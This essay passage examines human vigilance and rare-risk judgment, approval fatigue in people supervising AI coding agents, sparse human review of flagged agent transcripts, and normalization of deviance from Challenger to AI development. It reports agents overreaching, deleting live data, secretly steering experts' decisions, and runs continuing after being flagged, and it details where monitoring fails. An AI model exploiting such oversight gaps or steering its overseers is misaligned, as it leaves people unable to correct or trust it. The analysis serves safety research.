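When targets are rare, people don't seem to miss as many as they would if they followed the formula. If the searchers in the 2005 experiment started out unbiased, missing 7% of targets implies a sensitivity of about 3. At that sensitivity, minimizing errors at 1% prevalence would have meant missing about half of the targets, but they missed 30%.

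People act on the consequences they feel themselves. A false alarm delays and annoys an engineer at once, while a missed catastrophe mostly harms other people, as Manheim pointed out. The engineer's threshold for raising an alarm could therefore be much too high, even if the company believes that a miss would be a disaster.

The theory also changes how to interpret Mackworth's result. When researchers count false alarms as well as detections, they find that much of the vigilance decrement is a rising threshold. Klein and Feltmate quote a 1970s review that consistently found a rising threshold but often found no drop in sensitivity, and a drop of about 20% when there was one. The later meta-analysis of 138 conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them. Critics replied that watchers make so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall, so a rising threshold reduces only detections,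 which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Some recent analyses point instead to lapses, moments when the watcher isn't attending at all. Klein and Feltmate think that some apparent losses of sensitivity are artifacts but that it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

One explanation for the rising threshold is that people start a watch expecting more targets than there are, then gradually lower their expectations. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. If it is right, part of the vigilance decrement is the prevalence effect developing over an hour or so.

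This makes planted tests harder to interpret. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper on measuring vigilance, warns that detection rates alone hide changes in how willing people are to respond. A company that plants dangerous commands should therefore also count how many harmless ones its reviewers refuse. If reviewers catch fewer planted dangers and also refuse fewer harmless commands, they may just need more evidence before they refuse. If they still refuse as many harmless commands as before, they are probably getting worse at telling the two apart.

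### Learning a risk from experience

A reviewer's threshold depends on how likely they think danger is, and people learn this from descriptions or from their own experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read the figure on a government website and worry. The doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure.

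To test whether people treat rare events differently when they learn about them from experience, Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half of the students read the odds. The others could click two unmarked buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for real. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and it resembles paying for a precaution. It was chosen by 64% of the students who had read the odds, but only 28% of those who had learned from the buttons. In all six problems, the students who learned from experience chose as if the rare event mattered less than it did to those who read the odds, though in one problem the difference could have been due to chance.

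Much of this comes from small samples. The typical student clicked 15 times before choosing, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true odds suggest. Small samples tend to underrepresent rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some event, they should see it twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never and only about 323 will see it more than twice. The problem gets much worse with rarer events. Someone who has handled 100 cases has a 90% chance of never having seen a one-in-a-thousand event.

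In the problem with the rare large loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

Critics have objected that this result reflects sampling rather than psychology, because the students reasoned sensibly from what they had seen and many had not seen the rare event. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling is not the full explanation. Hertwig and colleagues had already found that recent draws counted for more. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half only 59%. Rare events are seldom recent, so people may give them too little weight even when they have a large sample and could state the odds correctly. Showing people the true odds would fix a sampling problem, but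 would not do much for someone who already knows the odds and is swayed by a quiet month.

Catastrophes are extreme as well as rare, which might make people less likely to overlook them. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people underweighted a rare outcome less when it was also extreme, though rarity had a considerably larger effect. But the people in that experiment had seen the extreme outcome happen. A safety engineer has seen thousands of harmless runs and no catastrophes, while a member of the public may only have read about the danger. They could disagree about the risk for the same reason as the doctor and the parents, even if they accept the same numbers.

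### When threats become rare and people see more of them

Rarity can also make people more likely to say they see what they are looking for, the reverse of the effect described so far. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they began to cut the share from the blue half of the range, from 50% down to 6%. As those dots became rarer, the students called more of the purplish dots blue.

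The same thing happened with more serious judgments. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another study, 84 students judged 240 research proposals as members of a mock ethics board. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the borderline ones, such as a proposal to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would make them itch. In the versions with dots, it did not help to warn students that blue dots would become rarer, to tell them to be consistent, or to offer $10 to the five most consistent.

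Lyu and colleagues, who included both Levari and Wolfe, explained much of the conflict. In many of the experiments on missed targets, people got computer feedback after each answer on whether they were right, but Levari's students got none. Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback on the same people, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't.

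One possible explanation is that people adjust their standard for saying "yes" based on whatever information they have. Without feedback, they can notice only that they are saying "yes" less often than before, so they suspect that they have become too strict and loosen their standard. With feedback, they can see their mistakes. When nearly everything is harmless, more of those mistakes are false alarms, so they tighten their standard.

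Giving and withholding feedback do not have exactly opposite effects. Fingerprint examiners missed more rare matches when they got feedback, but without it they did not broaden what they counted as a match. Caruso and colleagues report that in visual search generally, removing feedback shrinks or eliminates the bias toward "no" but does not reliably reverse it. People who had just worked with feedback tended to keep their strict threshold after it stopped.

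People are likely to widen their idea of a threat when the category is vague, they judge cases one at a time, threats used to be common, and nobody tells them whether they were right. They are likely to miss more threats when the target is well defined and they quickly learn that most of what they passed was harmless, or when they have to search through clutter and decide when to stop. A reviewer who reads transcripts for "concerning" behavior is closer to the first case, and may begin to flag mere clumsiness if agents start to behave better. An engineer who approves commands is closer to the second, because each approved command runs and nothing breaks.

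Flagging more cases would look like vigilance, but it would take up time and might not catch many more serious ones. Levari's students mainly changed their judgments of ambiguous cases in the middle of the range, since their judgments of the most extreme cases had little room to change.

Feedback at work is also more lopsided than it was in any of these experiments, where the computer told people about both their misses and their false alarms. In a company, a false alarm is discovered within the hour, when a colleague investigates and finds nothing, while a miss may not be discovered for months, if ever. Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of such incomplete feedback are unknown, though it could plausibly push thresholds even higher than in the laboratory.

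## What happens to people who supervise AI agents all day?

An airport screener's whole job is to look for danger, but an engineer who supervises an AI agent is usually trying to get software written, and every approval prompt interrupts that. Until 2026, anyone estimating how often such an engineer would catch a dangerous command had to extrapolate from studies of nurses, baggage images and colored dots. There are now a few direct measurements, and the results of the largest are discouraging.

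### One dangerous command

Before Anthropic let software take over most approvals in Claude Code, it wanted to know whether the software was at least as safe as a person clicking through prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

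Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and did as well late in a session as early.

These testers would have added little as a second line of defense. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers refused 6 of those, about 5%. They refused 137 of the 937 it blocked, about 15%. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although six is a small number.

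The same article includes Anthropic's data on ordinary users, who approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. But they reject 39% of the plans in which Claude Code describes what it intends to do. They therefore reject plans thirteen times as often as permission prompts, and clearly don't approve everything the agent proposes. That doesn't mean they would catch a dangerous plan. They presumably reject most plans because they wanted something else, and nobody has published a test with a dangerous one. Users also see far fewer plans than commands, and a plan tends to arrive while they are still thinking about the task.

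Many users have stopped seeing the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had at some point turned all prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run unasked, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the remaining prompts. If people mostly exempt commands they consider routine, those prompts should be riskier, yet the approval rate has gone up. Perhaps the agents have improved, or Anthropic calculated the two figures differently.

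### How much of the failure is fatigue?

The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session, which looks like approval fatigue, but this decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Testers who met the command early still missed it 83% of the time, and if everyone had stayed at that rate, they would have missed about 874 commands. Either something else explains the other misses, or the testers were already fatigued when they started.

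The testers were professionals, and some had probably clicked through so many similar prompts in earlier work that they were habituated before the session began. Comparing them with people who had never used a coding agent would help settle this, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

The testers also had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. A tester who did read a command to delete everything could reasonably conclude that it would delete a vendor's dummy files. An engineer working on their own project would probably do better. It isn't known how much better, but an engineer who caught dangerous commands four times as often as these testers would still miss nearly half of them.

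The late testers may have done worse for some reason other than being late. Anthropic says that the swap came partway through each session, but not whether the vendor randomized its position. If it didn't, the people who had answered 50 prompts before the swap may have differed from the others from the start. For example, they may have been people who click quickly and would have missed the command at any point. Randomizing the position wouldn't fully solve this, because only people with long sessions can see a command after 50 prompts. The late group was also fairly small. If the catch rate never rose as sessions went on, an overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 300 testers saw the command that late, and about 15 of them caught it.

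Nor did Anthropic report trying a prompt that looks different, which would help to separate habituation from plain tiredness or impatience.

We also don't know how often the testers refused harmless commands, which we would need to calculate their sensitivity. If they refused them roughly as often as ordinary users refuse prompts in general, 3% of the time, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, compared with about 3 for the searchers in the 2005 experiment. After 50 prompts, the testers refused a clearly dangerous command 5% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind. Both figures suggest that most testers weren't reading the commands.

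Or perhaps some of them couldn't read the commands. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, calls them paid developers. The difference matters because someone who doesn't know what a command does will approve it however alert they are.

Anthropic published all this to justify a product change that it expects to make customers more productive, so it had a motive to make manual review look bad. However, an outside vendor ran the sessions, and the result reflects poorly on a safeguard that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4%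 of those under the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the gap could partly reflect who chose which. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is odd if the study generalizes to those users, but it makes more sense if people pay more attention when the stakes are high and they will bear the consequences.

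### Supervisors who did better

In other tests, people have refused far more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions served the user's tasks. The other seven were overreach, things nobody had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

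One group of 34 people decided on every action as it came up. They approved 40% of the overreaching actions (96 of 238, or seven per person) and 94% of the actions that the tasks required. One of the seven overreaching actions, calling the airport to confirm a flight, was hardly objectionable, and 30 of the 34 people approved it. Without it, the approval rate for overreaching actions falls to 32%.

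These people refused about 60% of the bad requests. The testers in the coding study refused 14%, even though a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognize than an unrequested $12 insurance policy.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on more than 40,000 rounds of a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed a third of them, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to erase the whole disk. Some of this success came from denying many commands, including safe ones. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

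| | Coding study | Simulated day, deciding on every action | Browser game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | About a third |
| Requests per person | More than 50 in long sessions | 18 | About 10 per round |
| What people read | A command | A description in plain language | A command |
| What people were there to do | Write software | Judge the agent's actions | Judge the agent's actions |
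| Bad requests refused | 14% | 60% | 66% (88% of obviously destructive ones) |

The game's players read raw commands under time pressure and still caught most of the destructive ones. Technical language therefore doesn't stop everyone from spotting bad requests, though people who seek out such a game probably know more about commands than most. In both the game and the simulated day, unlike in the coding study, bad requests were frequent, sessions were short, and judging the requests was the whole task. No study has varied these one at a time. Rarity can't easily account for the whole gap in detection, since the searchers in the 2005 experiment still found most of their targets when these were rare. The biggest difference may be that the coding study's testers thought they were there to write code, whereas the searchers were looking for targets.

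An engineer at work is in the same position as the testers in all three respects, so the coding study is probably the better guide to practice, even though its testers had less at stake.

Yan's participants had two more advantages. Before the simulated day began, they answered eight questions about what they would want an assistant to do on its own, which must have started them thinking about the subject. They also read plain-language descriptions that named the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

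Real prompts are often much less helpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user the information they needed (a few reports fall into both groups). One prompt asked the user to approve a dense one-line script to replace a single word in a file. Another asked to run a project's setup script, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Even a careful reviewer would have had no grounds to refuse. We can't estimate from these reports how often prompts work, because people rarely publicly report a disaster that a prompt prevented.

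### Deciding in advance

If people tire of prompts, the assistant could instead ask them once, before the work starts. Yan's experiment tested this too. A second group of 35 people wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and looking at private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could always go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it. They then went through the same simulated day.

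The group that saw fewer prompts, 11 on average instead of 18, blocked only 40% of the agents' overreach. After statistical adjustment, its block rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

The rules failed because most of them didn't decide anything. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the question back to them later. Every action that touched private information was overreach, so refusing them all would have blocked no legitimate actions, but 23 of the 35 people wanted the assistant to ask about those and only 10 ruled them out. They couldn't know this when they wrote the rule, so wanting to see each case was reasonable. When the overreaching requests came back as prompts, the rule-writers approved 133 of 199, or 67%, compared with 40% in the group without rules.

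Differences in who saw the prompts don't fully explain this. The strictest people wrote "never" rules, so the prompts went to the more permissive ones, but that alone would have left the rule-writers blocking about as much in total as the other group. Instead, counting every overreaching action, whether a rule or a person decided it, 60% went through with the rules and 40% without them. The groups weren't fully randomized, because Yan added rule-writers after the random assignment had ended. Among people assigned at random, the gap was 25 percentage points, though only 16 of them were rule-writers.

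Yan's data don't show why people who had written rules approved more. Writing the rules may have falsely reassured them that they had already dealt with the danger. All the groups reported feeling firmly in control, to about the same degree, even though one let through one and a half times as much overreach as another. This is consistent with false reassurance but doesn't prove it.

In a third group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to 44 people. The ten included all seven overreaching actions, so most of what these people saw was bad. They refused 54%, slightly less than the people who reviewed all 18. A session of 18 prompts is probably too short for fatigue to matter much, so the result is weak evidence about a long working day. But it is some evidence against assuming that people will look harder at requests when software has removed harmless ones.

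### What developers say about their own attention

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 70% said they pay close attention to permissions.

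That last figure is hard to reconcile with a 97% approval rate and a 14% catch rate. The survey covered different people, volunteers from the researchers' contacts and online forums, who may care more about permissions than most. But people are also poor judges of their own attention, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who became less careful is higher than the third who admitted it. People may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, but in the interviews, where people had to explain themselves, almost half described a partial understanding or none.

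Most respondents check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) or when a request is unexpected (64%). About a third watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Others relax because the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar ones and "stopped caring". Another, with three hours left to deliver something, said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

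The term "approval fatigue" therefore covers several different things. The first interviewee sounds habituated. Someone who watches a reliable agent less closely is making a judgment about risk, which may be right or wrong. Relaxing inside a sandbox is often sensible. The person with the deadline may know what could go wrong but be too busy to check.

Reading the requests needn't take long. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request when they decided on every action, and at that pace a hundred requests would take 13 minutes. Commands take longer to understand than plain descriptions, but the interruptions are probably a bigger problem than the reading time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent. Another said there were too many requests to go through them all.

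Salerno and colleagues warn that this makes it risky for permission systems to learn from a user's past decisions what to allow in future, as some proposed systems would. If the user gave many of those approvals in haste or out of habit, the system would turn them into standing permissions, and the user would never see those requests again.

### Fifty transcripts a week

The people who review flagged transcripts inside AI companies have a very different job. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed about it. At Anthropic, software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the software flags one or two of every thousand transcripts, people read at most about one in a million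 overall. The report estimates that OpenAI escalates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions.

Fifty a week is ten per working day for the whole company, which is few enough to read closely and probably too few for habituation to be the main problem. Like the people in the simulated day and the game, these reviewers are also there to judge what the agent did. But they get little feedback about anything they miss, and if nearly all of the 50 are harmless, the rarity of dangerous cases could still make them slow to call something dangerous.

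Nobody outside the companies knows how well their human reviewers do. Apollo has tested the software checks at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable test of the human reviewers, though one may exist unpublished. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The public has a catch rate for paid testers who guard dummy files, but not for the few people who are supposed to notice a model working against its developer.

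A small team could also be overwhelmed quickly. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, a team reading 50 a week would take almost two years to get through them. Reviewers would speed up in an emergency, but they would then be rushing, like the developer with three hours left.

Supervisors can notice a problem quickly and still be slow to stop it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, software flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Either the decision to stop the run or the shutdown itself was slow, though one case can't show what is typical.

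Pressure to take people out of the process is growing. Pistillo and colleagues quote a figure from Anthropic that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Anyone who reads carefully is visibly delaying the work. For now, people make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but agents increasingly prepare the options.

Close reading may not be enough for decisions of that kind. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial on how agents shape experts' research decisions. In 86% of cases, participants chose the option their agent was secretly favoring. Grigorev made the same kind of mistake when he read his agent's argument for the destroy command and found it logical. The 86% figure would be more informative if compared with how often people pick those options without an agent's advice, since some may have been good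 choices anyway.

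## How does a run of safe outcomes make a growing danger look normal?

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger to a fault its engineers had studied closely. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals called O-rings let hot gas escape from a joint in a booster rocket. NASA had known for years that gas was damaging these seals. Its engineers examined the damage after flights, analyzed it and defended their conclusions in formal reviews, and each time they agreed that the shuttle could fly again.

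The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. NASA's engineers noticed the damage, held the reviews and followed the rules, so they were neither habituated to the damage nor reckless.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The presidential commission that investigated the accident gave a simpler explanation. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, warned NASA that cold could keep the O-rings from sealing. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled the engineers, and the shuttle launched at 36°F. The commission also listed earlier times when NASA managers seemed to have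 broken the agency's own rules, so it looked as if they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

Vaughan started from the same view, because she was looking for an example of misconduct for a book. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how she picked the three most controversial violations to study in depth and found, 13 months into the project, that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. For example, after severe O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager then waived it before every remaining flight up to Challenger. Members of the commission were furious because they thought "waive" meant "ignore". At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and justified an exception.

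Vaughan went on to reconstruct nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters from documents in the National Archives. The same five steps kept recurring:

1. Engineers found O-ring damage after a flight and identified it as a sign of possible danger.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the problem.
3. Engineers analyzed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back.

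When engineers first accepted damage, they set a numerical standard for how much was tolerable, and the safe flight that followed made it a precedent. They then compared the next damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan describes "an incremental descent into poor judgment" in which small decisions over nine years moved the limit far from the conservative standard of 1977.

She found little sign that managers had bullied the engineers into it. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the assessments that called the boosters an acceptable risk. They weren't afraid to stop a flight, and had once caused a two-month delay. But on the night before the launch, they were arguing against a record they had helped create, and they had too little data on cold weather to win the argument.

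NASA's reviews were supposed to catch this kind of drift. The Flight Readiness Review had four tiers, was open to everyone and was deliberately adversarial. At the lowest tier, engineers brought thick packets of charts and argued all day. By the top tier, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the contradictory data. Outside safety regulators inspected rarely and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious.

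Other problems also took up managers' attention. One booster manager told Vaughan he spent far more time each day on parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas eroding O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

Something like habituation also happened with words. In 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a memo that later readers took for a desperate alarm. But NASA graded each of the shuttle's 60,000 parts by what would happen if it failed, and "catastrophe" was the official name of one grade. More than 700 parts had the same grade as the boosters, so managers thought the memo was repeating what they already knew. When people at NASA were really worried, they said there might be "a bad day".

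### What could 24 safe flights rule out?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because the agency kept flying with damaged seals after doing so safely before. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers relied on analysis as well as past safe flights. But those flights strongly influenced them, so it matters how much evidence of safety 24 successful flights could provide.

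Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of disaster and that the flights are independent. The chance of n safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run this good would have happened only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this shortcut to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in more than 30 cases. For 24 flights, the shortcut gives 12.5% and the exact formula gives 11.7%. NASA's record was therefore consistent with losing a shuttle on about one flight in nine.

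The true risk was probably below this upper bound. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights of all kinds, 121 had failed, or about 4%. If the shuttle had been no safer than that, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. With a risk of 1%, the chance would have been 79%. The safe flights were good evidence against a risk of 12%, but they were weak evidence that the risk was 1% rather than 4%, because they were only about twice as likely at 1%.

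Counting flights only as safe or unsafe also discards the best evidence NASA had. Several of the "safe" flights came back with damaged seals. An engineer could have learned more from how the damage varied with temperature, for example, than from the number of shuttles that landed.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, and that the risk stays the same. But *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), an analysis by NASA's own safety staff, found that the shuttle's risk of losing a crew changed in steps over the program's 30 years instead of falling smoothly as engineers gained experience. The risk could even rise when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance. Challenger's last launch also took place in colder weather than any of the 24 shuttle launches before it.

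### A run of safe releases

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. If a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk per release is 14%. To rule out a risk of one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 safe releases, which no developer will reach in a useful amount of time.

But successive models differ much more than successive shuttle flights did, and developers build each one to be more capable than the last. At best, the formula gives an upper limit on the average risk of past releases. Suppose, for illustration, that the first release carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe and that the risk doubles with each new model. The developer has a 77% chance of getting through eight releases without a catastrophe, but the ninth carries a risk of about 26%. After eight safe releases, the developer would see a long safe record, and anyone who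 had urged caution each time would seem to have been wrong eight times.

A release can be treated as many trials rather than one, because people use a popular model billions of times. A billion safe conversations limit the risk per conversation to about three in a billion, but the next billion could still contain three catastrophes without contradicting that record. The next billion may also differ from the last, because users find new things to do with a model and attackers keep looking for weaknesses.

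A safe record is still some evidence of safety. If people predicted that models of a certain ability would cause a disaster within months, and several such models have been in use for a year without one, those people should lower their estimates of the risk. They have less reason to lower them for a model that can do things its predecessors couldn't.

### When a near miss reassures people

NASA's managers knew about the damaged seals, so they had a run of near misses to go on as well as a run of successes. People often misread near misses too. In Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the failed manager differently from both.

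In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the risk. A formula for calculating risk may therefore not solve the problem. Someone could accept that 24 safe flights prove little, state the risk correctly, and still feel safe enough to launch. This effect goes beyond the tendency to underweight rare events that people have seldom or never seen, because here people know that something nearly went wrong.

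Expertise gives little protection against this effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague, in which ordinary people and professional risk analysts decided how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had escaped a flood by chance bought less, and some bought none. Those who had escaped a hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate before the next one.

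The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened offset this effect and led them to take more precautions. The pattern held for hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the reassuring kind of near miss "resilient" and the alarming kind "vulnerable". If a tree happens to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the near miss is resilient if the owner thinks about the undamaged house and vulnerable if the owner thinks about the tree.

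Near misses seem to alarm people less than they reassure them. In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who had read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions before a hurricane than people who had read about one with obvious bad effects or about none at all. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, concludes that a frightening near miss mostly just cancels the reassurance. It leaves people about as likely to take precautions as those who have heard nothing, unless it is as vivid as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant (Sandman, 2014).

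Most of these results come from asking people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Evidence from real evacuations is less gloomy. Dillon cites a 1998 study of South Carolina residents during two hurricanes in 1996, Bertha and then Fran. Bertha missed them and struck North Carolina, but having evacuated unnecessarily played only a minor role in their decisions when Fran approached.

Sandman points out that it can be reasonable to feel reassured by a near miss, depending on whether people already know how often near misses turn into accidents. If a plant's safety staff know that one near miss in 50 ends in an explosion, more near misses mean more danger. If nobody knows the ratio, every near miss that ends harmlessly is some evidence that the defenses work. A worker who has "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times may reasonably conclude that it wasn't so close to exploding,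 but 24 near misses would be too few to support that conclusion.

### Are AI developers drifting in the same way?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) that AI developers are set up to treat a growing danger as normal. They compare these developers with the organizations behind three disasters: Challenger, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in which faulty sensor data led software to push the planes' noses down. They identify four mechanisms.

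| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | At AI developers, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | With NASA behind schedule, people who urged caution had to prove that a flight was unsafe | Companies and countries are racing, so a test that might delay a release is unwelcome |
| False assurance from prior success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster seems to vindicate both the model and the tests |
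| Structural secrecy, in which the division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act | Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with small anomalies informally, so nobody analyzed them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or influence the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the government nominally oversaw | Developers define, run and enforce their own tests |

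The argument is strongest on false assurance, because the statistics support it regardless of one's view of the companies. Production pressure is also hard to deny. The evidence for structural secrecy comes partly from public statements by safety researchers who quit, and they are more likely than those who stayed to have had their warnings ignored. "Erosion" doesn't describe the last mechanism very well, because AI developers had almost no independent oversight to begin with, and laws such as California's have added some.

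NASA had a standard for its seals and moved away from it step by step. In AI, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, industry practice becomes the standard because no mature one exists. That may be just as dangerous, but it makes drift harder to demonstrate, because nobody can measure how far a model's behavior has departed from what is safe in the way an engineer can measure how deeply gas has eroded a rubber ring.

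Barkett and colleagues write that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it, and that it is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they suggest tracking revisions to the companies' safety policies. Learning should produce revisions that follow new safety information, whereas normalization should produce revisions that follow competitive events and use increasingly permissive language.

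In February 2026, Anthropic stopped binding itself unilaterally to its most ambitious standards. That fits the prediction of drift, because it made the company's promises depend more on what its competitors do. OpenAI paused a large training run in August after a security incident, which fits the prediction of learning. Two decisions at different companies can't settle the question, but the test is a good one, and the policies are public.

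The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower version of the argument in a December 2025 essay. Willison quotes him in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* as saying that companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though models don't consistently follow instructions. The problem is worst when an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads (prompt injection). Companies let such output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time it goes well, and they gradually become less careful or stop checking because "it worked last time".

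Rehberger's warning is in one respect stronger than the shuttle case, because an attacker can wait until many companies trust their agents, whereas the chance of cold weather didn't depend on how much NASA trusted its O-rings. The absence of attacks so far may only mean that attacking hasn't yet been worth the effort, so companies can't use even a very long safe record to put a useful upper limit on the risk.

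However, NASA followed its review procedures, unlike a company that skips human oversight because nothing has gone wrong. Willison describes organizations that get away with ignoring safety protocols until the attitude becomes part of their culture, which is closer to the theory of misconduct that Vaughan gave up. The difference affects the remedy, because an auditor can catch a company that skips its reviews but would have found every waiver signed at NASA in 1985.

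### Hindsight and the disasters that didn't happen

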